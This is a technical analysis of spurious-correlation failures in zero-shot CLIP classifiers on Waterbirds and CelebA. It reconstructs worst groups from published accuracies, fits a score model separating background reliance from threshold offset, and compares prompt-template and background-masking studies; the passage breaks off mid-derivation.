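|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 68.48% | 41.37% | 2,255 (933) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 83.72% | 31.93% | 642 (205) or 2,255 (720) |
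| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 80.64% | 35.36% | 642 (227) |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 84.27% | 78.89% | 180 (142), 7,535 (5,944) or 9,767 (7,705) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 81.20% | 73.35% | 2,480 (1,819), 7,535 (5,527) or 9,767 (7,164) |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 81.58% | 69.69% | 7,535 (5,251) or 9,767 (6,807) |

On Waterbirds, ResNet-50's worst group must be a waterbird group. ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy of 31.93% is consistent with both group sizes. But if a landbird group had that accuracy, the average could be at most 73.5% with test-set weights, and the reported average is 83.72%. So ViT-L/14's worst group is also a waterbird group. Neither the group-size check nor the limit on the average can distinguish waterbirds on land from waterbirds over water, because the two groups are the same size. Waterbirds on land is more likely to be the worst group, given the direction of the drop in every four-group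 result above.

Lu and colleagues do not print the four group accuracies for ViT-B/32, but the difference between the two landbird groups can be bounded from its average and worst-group accuracy. The average corresponds to 3,968 correct answers out of 5,794, of which 933 came from the worst group, landbirds on one of the two backgrounds. Even if the classifier got all 1,284 waterbirds right, at least 1,751 correct answers must have come from the other landbird group, which puts accuracy there at 77.6% or higher. Accuracy on landbirds therefore differed by at least 36 points between the two backgrounds.

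On CelebA, the accuracy for ViT-B/32 matches 142 correct answers on the 180 blond men. It also matches both non-blond groups, but they are so large that almost any figure would. A chance match with 180 images is rare, so blond men are the most likely worst group for this backbone. They cannot be the worst group for ViT-L/14, because 132 correct answers would give 73.33%, not the reported 73.35%. ResNet-50's figure rules out both blond groups, so its worst group is either non-blond men or non-blond women.

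The worst group thus changes with the backbone on both datasets. A reported gain in worst-group accuracy from one backbone to another may therefore compare accuracy on landbirds with accuracy on waterbirds, or accuracy on blond men with accuracy on dark-haired women. A method built to help one group can also fail to improve the worst group of another backbone.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report the same six averages and worst-group accuracies, to the second decimal. This suggests that they copied the earlier results or reran the same set-up, so the two papers should count as one measurement.

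### The 2022 survey by Zhang and Ré

Zhang and Ré's survey covers 11 models and nine benchmarks, but they did not test every model on every benchmark. They used seven image benchmarks to test the nine models that match images with texts: seven versions of CLIP and two of CLOOB, a relative of CLIP trained with a different contrastive loss. They tested the other two models, both versions of the language model GPT-Neo, on two collections of text.

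The table shows zero-shot results for CLIP's ResNet-50 on the image benchmarks and for the larger GPT-Neo model on the text benchmarks. Results are in per cent, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What separates the groups | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 92.2 | 36.6 | 55.6 |
| CelebA | Gender | 81.9 | 74.0 | 7.9 |
| Living-17 (animals) | Subclass | 86.7 | 6.0 | 80.7 |
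| Nonliving-26 (objects) | Subclass | 72.3 | 6.0 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10.001 (small photographs) | Source collection | 69.8 | 31.4 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10.02 (small photographs) | Source collection | 69.9 | 39.1 | 30.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | World region | 13.2 | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Product category | 86.7 | 79.4 | 7.3 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic group mentioned | 74.8 | 16.0 | 58.8 |

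Zhang and Ré found clear gaps between average and worst-group accuracy on every benchmark except FMoW and Amazon. The gap on FMoW is small only because the model misclassifies most images in every region.

The 80.7-point gap in the abstract comes from Living-17. The introduction to an early version of the paper attributes the 6.0% figure to CelebA, but the paper's results show that it also comes from Living-17. ViT-L/14 had a larger gap on the same benchmark, 82.6 points, with 86.6% average and 4.0% worst-group accuracy.

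Both worst-group figures probably rest on very few images. Living-17 draws on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs with 50 standard test images per category, and 6.0% and 4.0% match 3 and 2 correct answers out of 50. The simple formula for the margin of error is unreliable this close to zero. The Wilson interval, which works better here, puts the true accuracy behind 3 out of 50 between about 2% and 16%. Living-17 also has dozens of groups, which makes an unluckily low minimum more likely. Sampling error could not plausibly account for the whole gap between 6% and 87%, but it does make the exact size of the gap unreliable.

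On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré also tested other backbones:

| Model | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 90.0 | 33.6 | 56.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.8 | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 88.1 | 34.0 | 54.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.3 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| CLOOB ResNet-50 | 60.4 | 41.6 | 18.8 |
| CLOOB ResNet-50x4 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 27.0 |

CLOOB with a ResNet-50 has the smallest gap here, but it classifies only about 60% of images correctly when choosing between two classes. Its worst-group accuracy is 5 points higher than that of CLIP's ResNet-50, while its average accuracy is almost 32 points lower. Its gap is smaller mostly because it does worse on the easier images.

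The survey also reports two different worst-group accuracies for CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds without explaining why. The main results give 36.6%, but Zhang and Ré list 49.8% in an appendix to the early version, with an average of 91.0%. Sampling error cannot explain the 13-point gap if both figures come from the standard test images, and a zero-shot classifier has no random seed to vary, so something in the set-up must have differed. The most likely difference is the prompt template, since they tried several for each dataset.

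## Finding out whether the background or attribute causes the errors

A classifier that gets only 40% of waterbirds on land right may be treating the forest as evidence of a landbird. It may also favour "landbird" on every background, recognise waterbirds poorly everywhere, or be marked wrong for correct answers because some birds are mislabelled. These causes affect the four groups differently, so the group accuracies and a few controlled tests can usually distinguish them.

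### A model of the score

Suppose the zero-shot score u·w, which is positive when the classifier answers "waterbird", is a sum of four parts:

score = k + c·y + r·a + noise

Here y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a is +1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land backgrounds. The class signal c is the effect of the bird, the attribute signal r is the effect of the background, and k is the threshold offset. The noise covers everything else that varies between images, such as pose and lighting. It has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so c, r and k are in units of the noise's standard deviation.

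A waterbird on land has an average score of k + c − r. The classifier gets it right if the noise leaves the score above zero, which has probability Φ(k + c − r), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A landbird needs a negative score, so the sign of k is reversed in its probability. The table shows these probabilities for c = 1, r = 0.6 and k = −0.5, where the negative k favours "landbird".

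| Group | Accuracy | Example | Without offset | Without attribute signal | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | Φ(k + c + r) | 86% | 95% | 69% | 84% |
| Waterbirds on land | Φ(k + c − r) | 46% | 66% | 69% | 84% |
| Landbirds on land | Φ(−k + c + r) | 98% | 95% | 93% | 84% |
| Landbirds over water | Φ(−k + c − r) | 82% | 66% | 93% | 84% |

Removing only the offset raises worst-group accuracy from 46% to 66%, although the classifier still depends on the background as much as before. Average accuracy on the Waterbirds test set would fall from about 85% to 80%, because the offset favoured the more numerous landbirds. Removing the attribute signal as well brings accuracy to 84% in every group, and only a stronger class signal could raise it further.

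In general, worst-group accuracy in this model is Φ(c − |r| − |k|). An offset of 0.5 and an attribute signal of 0.5 lower it equally, so worst-group accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. However, which group is worst does show the direction of the offset. If water pushes the score towards "waterbird", the worst group is waterbirds on land when the classifier leans towards "landbird", and landbirds over water when it leans towards "waterbird". This would explain why the worst group on Waterbirds changes with the backbone.

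Wrong labels can be mistaken for either cause. Landbird species labelled as waterbirds look like an offset, and ducks in the background photographs look like reliance on the water. The only way to rule these out is to check the labels or repeat the measurement on a cleaned test set.

### Lemma 1 of Lu and colleagues

Lu and colleagues prove a more general form of the accuracy formula as Lemma 1 of their paper. They assume that the image embeddings of each group have a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score of an image from that group is then also normal, with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The group's accuracy is the probability that the score falls on the correct side of zero:

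accuracy = Φ( w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) ) for waterbirds, and Φ( −w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) ) for landbirds

The model above is the special case in which w·μ = k + c·y + r·a and the variance is 1 in every group. The lemma allows a nonzero offset k, since μ can take any value. But for the rest of their analysis, Lu and colleagues assume that one coordinate of the embedding is centred on a, another on y and the rest on zero. The group means are then symmetric about the origin, where the cut-off lies, so k is zero.

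Their own zero-shot results don't fit that assumption. Without an offset, and with equal noise in all groups, the two groups on their expected background would have the same accuracy as each other, as would the two on the unexpected background. Each pair makes up half of the test set, so average accuracy would be midway between the two. ViT-L/14 has an accuracy of 31.93% in its worst group and 83.72% on average, so its better pair would need an accuracy of 135.5%. For ResNet-50, the better pair would need 125.9%.

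Something else must therefore explain the difference in accuracy between the two classes, and the simplest candidate is an offset towards "landbird". The same two figures for ViT-L/14 imply that it classifies at least 88.8% of all landbirds correctly, but at most 66.0% of all waterbirds.

One of Lu and colleagues' main results is that the best single shift for the embeddings of all images with a given background is to subtract the midpoint between the two class means on that background. In their model, this removes exactly the attribute signal. If there is an offset, the midpoint contains it too, and the shift removes both. A gain from the shift would therefore not show that the background caused all the errors the shift corrected.

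### Fitting the model to published accuracies

The formulas in the table also work backwards. For each group, let z be the normal quantile of its accuracy, the number for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy. With the first letter for the bird and the second for the background (WL is waterbirds on land), the three quantities are

c = (z_WW + z_WL + z_LL + z_LW) / 4

r = (z_WW − z_WL + z_LL − z_LW) / 4

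k = (z_WW + z_WL − z_LL − z_LW) / 4

The four accuracies determine three quantities and leave one check on the model. If the model is right, (z_WW − z_WL − z_LL + z_LW) / 4 should be zero, apart from sampling error. This misfit measures how much more the background moves the scores of waterbirds than those of landbirds.

CLIPpy's accuracies, in the order of the formulas, are 76.9%, 74.9%, 84.1% and 80.0%, which give quantiles of 0.736, 0.671, 0.999 and 0.842. The table shows CLIPpy's fit beside the fits for the other two models in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*.

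| Model | Class signal | Attribute signal | Offset | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained CLIP | 0.27 | 0.44 | +0.13 | 0.01 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 1.35 | 0.43 | −0.49 | −0.10 |
| CLIPpy | 0.81 | 0.06 | −0.11 | −0.02 |

The two versions of CLIP have almost the same attribute signal, but the class signal is five times as strong in OpenAI's model. Worst-group accuracy is 70.1% for OpenAI's model and 38.8% for the retrained one. The retrained CLIP does badly in its worst group mainly because it is bad at telling the birds apart, so a moderate influence from the background is enough to decide its answer.

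For OpenAI's CLIP, the offset is slightly larger than the attribute signal. According to the fit, removing only the offset would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land from 70% to about 82%, and removing only the attribute signal would raise it to about 80%.

CLIPpy's attribute signal is only 0.06, with a sampling margin of about ±0.04. So its gap is small because it relies little on the background, not because an offset happens to cancel that reliance.

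The misfit for OpenAI's CLIP is larger than its sampling margin of about 0.06. Its sign means that the background shifts landbird scores more than waterbird scores, even though landbird accuracy drops less. Landbird accuracy starts at 99.1%, where a large change in the score causes few extra errors. Comparing percentage-point drops between classes can therefore give the wrong ranking of which class the background affects more.

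These models chose among three classes, and answers of "background" count as errors in every group, which the two-class fit cannot represent properly. The fit also measures signals only relative to the noise. If scores vary more among waterbirds than among landbirds, accuracy on waterbirds moves towards 50%, and part of that shift can appear in the fit as an offset. Finding out what in the background is responsible requires changing the images, because the attribute signal would also include the effects of stray birds in the scenery or a mismatch between the light on the bird and the light in the scene.

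### Moving the cut-off

Classifying the same images with a different cut-off tests directly for an offset. Requiring the score to exceed some value t instead of zero raises accuracy in both groups of one class and lowers it in both groups of the other. A suitable t for diagnosis is the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, with each background weighted equally. Any difference between backgrounds that remains within a class at that cut-off cannot come from the offset. Finding t requires class and background labels, so the resulting accuracy is no longer zero-shot.

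Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran something close to this test when they compared their method with mean-centring, which subtracts the average embedding from all embeddings. Subtracting the average image embedding ū lowers every score by the same amount, ū·w, so on the image side it acts as a change of cut-off. The results on Waterbirds were:

| Backbone | Worst group, plain | Worst group, centred | Average, plain | Average, centred |
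|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.37% | 47.19% | 68.48% | 70.52% |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.93% | 53.66% | 83.72% | 75.89% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.36% | 45.76% | 80.64% | 70.12% |

For ViT-L/14, a step that isn't specific to the background raised worst-group accuracy by almost 22 points. It would be a useful baseline for papers on new correction methods.

However, centring is a poor way to find the right cut-off. It makes the average score zero, but the average should be negative because Waterbirds has more than three landbirds for each waterbird. Centring therefore overcorrects and biases the classifier towards "waterbird". In the worked example, it would change the offset from −0.5 to about +0.56, and landbirds over water would become the worst group, at 44% accuracy.

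The worst group appears to have switched class after centring. The published centred results for ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 match whole numbers of correct answers among 2,255 landbirds (1,210 and 1,032) but not among 642 waterbirds. The figure for ViT-B/32 matches neither group size, which is a reason for some caution about this check.

They also show that the models still rely on the background after the shift. Even if centred ViT-L/14 classified every waterbird correctly, it would need at least 84.4% accuracy on the other landbird group to reach its average of 75.89%. Its landbird accuracy therefore still differs by more than 30 points between backgrounds, and the same calculation gives a similar result for ResNet-50. So both causes contribute to the errors of these two backbones.

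Comparing scores directly avoids the choice of a cut-off. The measure is how often a random waterbird on land has a higher score than a random landbird over water. An offset raises both scores equally, so it does not change the result. In the worked example, the waterbird has the higher score 71% of the time, compared with 99% when both birds are on their expected backgrounds. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) plots a related quantity, the margin between the probabilities of the two classes, for three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds. The subgroup whose background conflicts with its class is clearly separate from the other and lies towards the negative end.

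### Erasing or replacing the background

In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) used the outlines of the birds to erase the backgrounds of Waterbirds images, then classified the original and edited images with three CLIP backbones and the usual two prompts. Without the backgrounds, accuracy rose in both groups that had an unusual background, fell consistently for waterbirds on water, and changed relatively little for landbirds on land.

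Accuracy rose in both unusual groups, which is good evidence that CLIP relies on the background, because a change in the offset would have raised accuracy in one and lowered it in the other. Dai and Joshi also conclude that CLIP depends more on the background for waterbirds over water than for landbirds on land. This does not follow, because an offset towards "landbird" is enough to explain why removing the background lowers accuracy more on waterbirds over water. In the worked example, the background is equally important for both classes, but removing it lowers accuracy by 17 points on waterbirds over water and by only 5 on landbirds on land.

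Erasing the background may also favour one of the prompts, because a bird on an empty background is an unusual picture. A study can check for this by repeating the test with several plain colours. If changing the colour raises accuracy for one class and lowers it for the other, the fill itself affects the offset.

Automatically drawn masks allow the same test on images without outlines. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to propose a mask for each object in an image. They put each object on a grey background, cropped the image around it, enlarged the crop to the original size and classified it with CLIP. They then had to choose which object's prediction to use. One rule chose the mask with the highest probability for the true label. Another used no labels and chose the mask with the lowest uncertainty across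 five CLIP models.

| Masking for ViT-L/14 | Worst group on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| None | 83.6% |
| Grey background, mask chosen with the true label | 96.0% |
| Grey background, mask chosen without labels | 86.8% |

The 96.0% is an upper limit, because a rule that uses the true label counts an image as correct if any of its masks produces that label, even a mask of the wrong object. The 86.8% is an underestimate, because its rule sometimes picks a piece of background. Cropping also makes the bird larger, which could strengthen the class signal, so some of the gain may not come from removing the background. The starting point of 83.6% is far above the other plain results for ViT-L/14, which are all below 60%. Its set-up must differ in some way, and the gains may not carry over to the usual one.

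Rubinstein and colleagues also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra input and keeps the background visible. With masks chosen by the true label, its worst-group accuracy rose from 79.8% to 89.1%, less than with the grey background. The scenery evidently still affects the result when the mask marks the bird.

Masking can also show that the background is not the main problem. CounterAnimal consists of natural photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, and ViT-L/14 was 15.0 points less accurate on the unusual ones. When the backgrounds were replaced with grey, the difference was still 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the unusual photographs are harder for reasons unrelated to the background. Imperfect masks may account for some of the remaining difference, but it is more than half of the original and too large to ignore. Waterbirds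 is less likely to have such a difference in difficulty because the same mix of birds appears on both backgrounds.

An even better design would place each bird on both backgrounds and compare its two scores. The class signal and the offset cancel in the difference, leaving twice the attribute signal plus noise. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* describes a pipeline that could produce such pairs, although its purpose is to make training images. A detector separates the bird from the scene, a generative model fills the hole, and the pipeline recombines birds and scenes at random. It draws two masks with different thresholds so little background remains around the bird and little of the bird remains in the background. This matters for a test too, because a rim of water around a gull would keep part of the cue the test is supposed to remove.

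### Removing location from the image encoder

Balasubramanian and colleagues changed the encoder instead of the images. The final embedding of a vision transformer is approximately a sum of contributions from its parts, mainly attention heads, which combine information from different image patches, and small networks called MLPs. The researchers scored each part by how closely its contribution followed the whole embedding along directions for words such as "sea", "beach", "forest" and "desert". They picked the ten parts most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each part's contribution with its average over the Waterbirds images.

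This replacement suits the question well because it removes what those parts contribute about an individual image but keeps their average contribution, so it should leave the offset roughly unchanged. Any large gain would have to come from something other than a change in the offset.

They ran the experiment on their cleaned version of Waterbirds, with CLIP and five image encoders trained without text. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained on labelled photographs, and DINO and DINOv2 on unlabelled ones. The signals in the table come from fitting the score model to the four group accuracies before and after the removal. DINOv2 has no fit because its accuracy on landbirds on land rounds to 100%, which has no finite quantile.

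| Encoder | Worst group | Attribute signal | Class signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.7% → 74.4% | 0.73 → 0.16 | 0.78 → 0.82 |
| DeiT | 73.3% → 81.5% | 0.78 → 0.46 | 1.49 → 1.51 |
| DINO | 80.0% → 91.1% | 0.62 → 0.09 | 1.52 → 1.56 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% → 97.8% | no fit | no fit |
| Swin | 83.4% → 87.1% | 0.65 → 0.56 | 1.75 → 1.84 |
| MaxViT | 77.7% → 81.4% | 0.51 → 0.37 | 1.30 → 1.30 |

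For CLIP, the removal eliminated almost four fifths of the attribute signal and left the class signal intact. The offset stayed close to zero, moving from −0.07 to −0.04. Accuracy fell where the background had been helping, from 92.0% to 81.4% on waterbirds over water and from 94.8% to 85.7% on landbirds on land. This pattern is what reliance on the background would produce, and it is the clearest evidence of a cause among these tests. A control that removed ten unrelated parts would strengthen this evidence.

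Before the removal, DeiT's attribute signal was slightly larger than CLIP's, but DeiT had almost twice the class signal and much higher worst-group accuracy. Like the earlier fit of the two CLIP versions, this suggests that weak recognition of the birds is a large part of why CLIP does poorly on Waterbirds. After the removal, CLIP's class signal of 0.82 would give only about 79% accuracy in every group, even with no attribute signal and no offset.

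*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reached a similar result by editing the finished embedding. The paper splits each embedding into learned concepts, uses text descriptions to identify those about the background, and rebuilds the embedding without them. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6% and reduced the gap by 17.8%.

### Maps of the embeddings

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) looked for reliance on the background or attribute by plotting CLIP's image embeddings with t-SNE and UMAP, which draw high-dimensional vectors on a flat map and try to keep similar ones close together. On Waterbirds, the images separated clearly by background but poorly by class. The map looked much the same after ordinary fine-tuning on the Waterbirds training set, which tends to produce reliance on the background.

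The maps show that background accounts for much of the variation among embeddings, but this is weaker evidence than the confirmation You et al. take it to be that CLIP relies on spurious features. The zero-shot classifier uses only the part of an embedding along w. If the differences between land and water were perpendicular to w, the map would look the same and the background would cause no errors. The attribute signal r measures the part along w, which a plot of all directions together cannot show.

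They also applied GradCAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a network's output, to each of the four stages of a ResNet-50. In the last stage, the highlighted region was small and often lay on the background instead of the bird. This evidence is more relevant to whether the background causes the errors, but it consists of a few example pictures and gives no estimate of how many errors the background causes.

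Dai and Joshi instead compared prompts with pictures that did not contain the named object. "A photo of a camel" was more similar to deserts without camels than to pastures without cows, and the reverse was true for "a photo of a cow". They used 800 to 1,000 pictures of each kind and found similar results for polar bears and pandas, but not for dogs in forests and deserts. Because this test involves the match between text and image, it supports the idea that the scenery usually associated with a class name can influence w. It does not establish how much this happens for "waterbird".

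### Is the class in the embedding at all?

If accuracy is low in all four groups, the encoder may not represent the class well. The usual test is to train a linear classifier on the embeddings with extra weight on the rare groups. If this classifier is accurate in every group, the embeddings contain the class information, and the prompts produce a poor weight vector w.

Dai and Joshi did this for 29 CelebA attributes that correlate with gender, using ViT-L/14. Worst-group accuracy was above 75% for more than 25 of them and above 95% for the five easiest. You et al. likewise found that retraining only CLIP's last layer could greatly improve its worst-group accuracy. The encoder is therefore not the main obstacle for most such tasks. The test cannot show whether the attribute signal or the offset causes the errors, because training chooses both a new w and a new cut-off and so corrects the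 two together.

### Dark-haired men on CelebA

On CelebA, the usual explanation for the gap is that CLIP associates blond hair with women. *SegDebias* (2025), for instance, cites earlier findings that CLIP judges hair colour partly from gendered facial features such as the eyes or nose, which produces a difference between blond women and blond men. But Hasanebrahimi and colleagues name dark-haired men as the worst group. They show that these images' similarity scores for the dark-haired male and blond male prompts largely overlap, and attribute this to the strong correlation between hair colour and gender in the data.

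That explanation predicts the opposite pattern. If CLIP treats a male face as evidence against blond hair, dark-haired men should be the easiest group. In the score model, let y be +1 for blond hair and a be +1 for women. Accuracy is then Φ(−k + c + r) for dark-haired men and Φ(−k + c − r) for dark-haired women, so it is lower for the women whenever r is positive, whatever the offset.

An offset towards "blonde hair" would lower accuracy on both dark-haired groups, which could explain why the worst group is not a blond one. But without an attribute signal, the offset would give the same accuracy for dark-haired men and women. The published figures allow a test of this. If dark-haired men are the worst group and the classifier gets every blond person right, the average determines the accuracy on dark-haired women. Any error on blond people would mean that the accuracy on dark-haired women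 is higher than this.

| Backbone | Dark-haired men, if they are the worst group | Dark-haired women |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 78.89% | at least 84.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.35% | at least 82.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.69% | at least 85.7% |

The difference is at least 5 points for every backbone, far more than sampling error would produce in groups of this size. An offset alone therefore cannot explain why dark-haired men would be the worst group. Either something about men moves the score towards "blonde hair", or many of these men do not match "dark hair" well.

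The second explanation seems more likely, because the "dark" class includes bald and grey-haired men. If male faces make CLIP more likely to predict blond hair, it should classify blond men more accurately than blond women, whereas it should have no such advantage on blond men if the errors come from bald and grey-haired men. CelebA also has separate labels for black hair, grey hair and baldness, so a study could repeat the comparison with black-haired people only. If the difference between men and women disappears, the class description caused it.

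It is also unclear which backbone has dark-haired men as its worst group. In the same analysis, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues name landbirds over water as the worst group on Waterbirds. That could be true for ViT-B/32, but their averages rule it out for ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50. If the CelebA analysis also used ViT-B/32, it conflicts with the count of correct answers, which makes blond men the more likely worst group for that backbone but does not rule out dark-haired men. The four group accuracies for each backbone would show which group is worst.

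## How class names and prompt templates change the result

Published worst-group accuracies for plain zero-shot ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds include 27.6%, 31.93% and 59.38%. Prompt wording cannot fully explain these differences. Changing the template alone can change the accuracy by more than ten points, but two papers that print exactly the same prompts still report accuracies almost 20 points apart.

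### The conflicting baselines

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to remove background information from text embeddings. Its plain zero-shot results are useful here because the paper uses the same Waterbirds prompts as Zhang and Ré. The table gives average, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Source | Weights | Waterbirds prompts | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
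|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | From OpenCLIP, set not stated | "a photo of a waterbird" / "a photo of a landbird" | 83.72 / 31.93 | 80.64 / 35.36 |
| Ye and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | 88.6 / 27.6 | 88.7 / 41.0 |
| Setlur and colleagues | OpenAI or DataComp | "This is the image of a waterbird." / "This is the image of a landbird." | 91.97 / 59.38 | Not tested |
| Zhang and Ré | OpenAI | "This is a picture of a waterbird." / "This is a picture of a landbird." | 87.3 / 25.7 | 92.2 / 36.6 |
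| Chuang and colleagues | Not stated | The same as Zhang and Ré | 84.4 / 45.3 | 77.3 / 39.6 |

DataComp is a project that trained CLIP models on public collections of image-text pairs. Setlur and colleagues cite both its models and OpenAI's.

With identical prompts, the worst-group accuracy reported by Zhang and Ré differs from that reported by Chuang and colleagues by only 3 points for ResNet-50, but by 19.6 points for ViT-L/14. An unreported difference in wording would probably have affected both backbones, so the cause is more likely to be specific to ViT-L/14, such as different weights or the use of the 336-pixel version instead of the 224-pixel one.

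The 59.38% from Setlur and colleagues is probably the accuracy on a landbird group, whereas the 31.93% from Lu and colleagues' ViT-L/14 is for a waterbird group. Setlur and colleagues report four worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, each for a different set of prompts. All four match whole numbers of correct answers out of 2,255, the size of each landbird group. Three of them, including 59.38%, are impossible for a waterbird group, which has 642 images.

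If the group with 59.38% accuracy is a landbird group, the reported average of 91.97% must use training-set weights, because test-set weights would give at most 84.2%. With training-set weights, that group can only be landbirds over water, and accuracy on landbirds on land must be at least 91.1%. Accuracy on landbirds therefore still falls by more than 31 points when the background changes from land to water. The classifier's worst-group accuracy is higher than in the other papers, but this is no evidence that it relies less on the background, because a threshold offset that favours "landbird" less, or slightly favours "waterbird", could produce the same figures. Either the template or the model weights could have caused such a shift.

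On CelebA the same papers report:

| Source | CelebA prompts | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | "a photo of a celebrity with ...", completed by "dark hair" or "blonde hair" | 81.20 / 73.35 | 81.58 / 69.69 |
| Ye and colleagues | Not stated | 80.5 / 74.0 | 81.6 / 75.2 |
| Setlur and colleagues | Not stated | 81.11 / 77.69 | Not tested |
| Zhang and Ré | "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair." / other class not stated | 71.9 / 62.1 | 81.9 / 74.0 |
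| Chuang and colleagues | Probably the same template with "dark hair" / "blond hair" | 87.6 / 72.8 | 82.3 / 75.9 |

Setlur and colleagues probably reversed the two attributes when they described the CelebA task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the spurious attribute. They report 81.11% average accuracy for the class and 99.15% for the spurious attribute, and gender is much easier to recognise than hair colour in these photographs. Their 81.11% is also close to the averages that Lu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues found for hair colour.

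The ResNet-50 averages on CelebA agree within a percentage point, but those for ViT-L/14 range from 71.9% to 87.6%. Group weights cannot explain this range, because CelebA's training and test splits have similar group proportions. The two extremes again come from Zhang and Ré and from Chuang and colleagues, who nearly agree on ResNet-50. This makes it more likely that their ViT-L/14 models or image preparation differed.

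### Templates with the class names fixed

Comparing templates within one paper avoids most of these problems, because the weights and images stay the same. Ye and colleagues used a general set of 80 templates to compare one template chosen at random (averaged over three runs), an ensemble of all 80, and their own method, SAGE, which selects a template for each image. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The "plain" column is their ordinary zero-shot baseline.

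| Set | Model | Plain | One at random | Ensemble of 80 | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 41.0 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 41.3 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 27.5 | 34.2 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 27.6 | 39.6 | 33.3 | 47.8 |
| Waterbirds | ALIGN | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Waterbirds | AltCLIP | 37.2 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 42.6 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 77.5 |
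| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 76.0 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| CelebA | ALIGN | 78.2 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 82.3 |
| CelebA | AltCLIP | 80.2 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy averages 12 points higher with the random templates than with the plain prompt, so at least one template must score at least 12 points higher. That is enough to account for the gap between Ye and colleagues' 27.6% and Lu and colleagues' 31.93%. It is well short of the 32-point gap between 27.6% and 59.38%, although some of the 80 templates may come closer. Ye and colleagues do not report results for individual templates or the spread across the three runs.

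Ensembling is the usual remedy for sensitivity to templates. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which embeds 80 hand-written prompts for each class, such as "a photo of a pear" and "a drawing of a pear", and averages the embeddings. Ye and colleagues average the similarities instead, which gives almost the same classifier.

For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, the ensemble has the highest average accuracy of the three, at 93.2%, compared with 92.1% for a random template and 90.2% for SAGE, but it has the lowest worst-group accuracy, at 33.3%. Ye and colleagues probably weighted the average by training-set group sizes, because with test-set weights a worst group at 33.3% would limit the average to 92.6%. With training-set weights, birds on their expected background make up 95% of the average, so a classifier that relies on the background can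 score well.

Averaging over templates could also lower worst-group accuracy directly. Each template adds random noise to an image's score. If a group's average score is on the wrong side of the cut-off, this noise moves some of its images to the right side by chance. An ensemble removes much of the noise, so the group's accuracy falls further below 50%. In the score model of the previous section, a fall from 39.6% to 33.3% would require the noise to shrink by about 39%.

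CelebA's worst groups are above 50%, so by this explanation the ensemble should raise their accuracy by reducing noise. Instead, it was worse than a random template for four of the five models. Something else must contribute, probably a difference in offset between the ensemble and the few templates that the random runs happened to use.

Ensembles do help the weakest classes on some other tasks. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) measured the mean accuracy of the 20 worst classes on a benchmark with many classes. With the bare class name, ViT-B/16 scored 1.8% on the worst classes and 60.7% overall. Using "a photo of a ..." raised worst-class accuracy to 4.4%, but overall accuracy fell slightly to 60.3%. An ensemble scored 6.3% on the worst classes and 63.8% overall. Overall accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how a prompt affects the worst classes. These results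 are for whole classes, not groups within a class. Averaging prompts can improve a poor class embedding, but it does not remove a background association that most of the templates share.

### How SAGE chooses a template

SAGE (Spuriousness-Aware Guided Exploration) chooses prompt templates separately for each image. For each template, it computes the similarity between the image and every class prompt. The template's separation score is the highest of these similarities minus the lowest. SAGE classifies the image by averaging the similarities from the K templates with the highest scores. By default K is 1, so each image gets a single template. The method needs no training, labels or description of the spurious attribute.

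With two classes the rule has a simple form. Let sⱼ = u·wⱼ be the score of the image under template j, positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird". The separation score is |sⱼ|, the size of the margin without its sign. SAGE picks the template with the largest margin and uses its answer, so it predicts "waterbird" exactly when

max over j of sⱼ + min over j of sⱼ > 0

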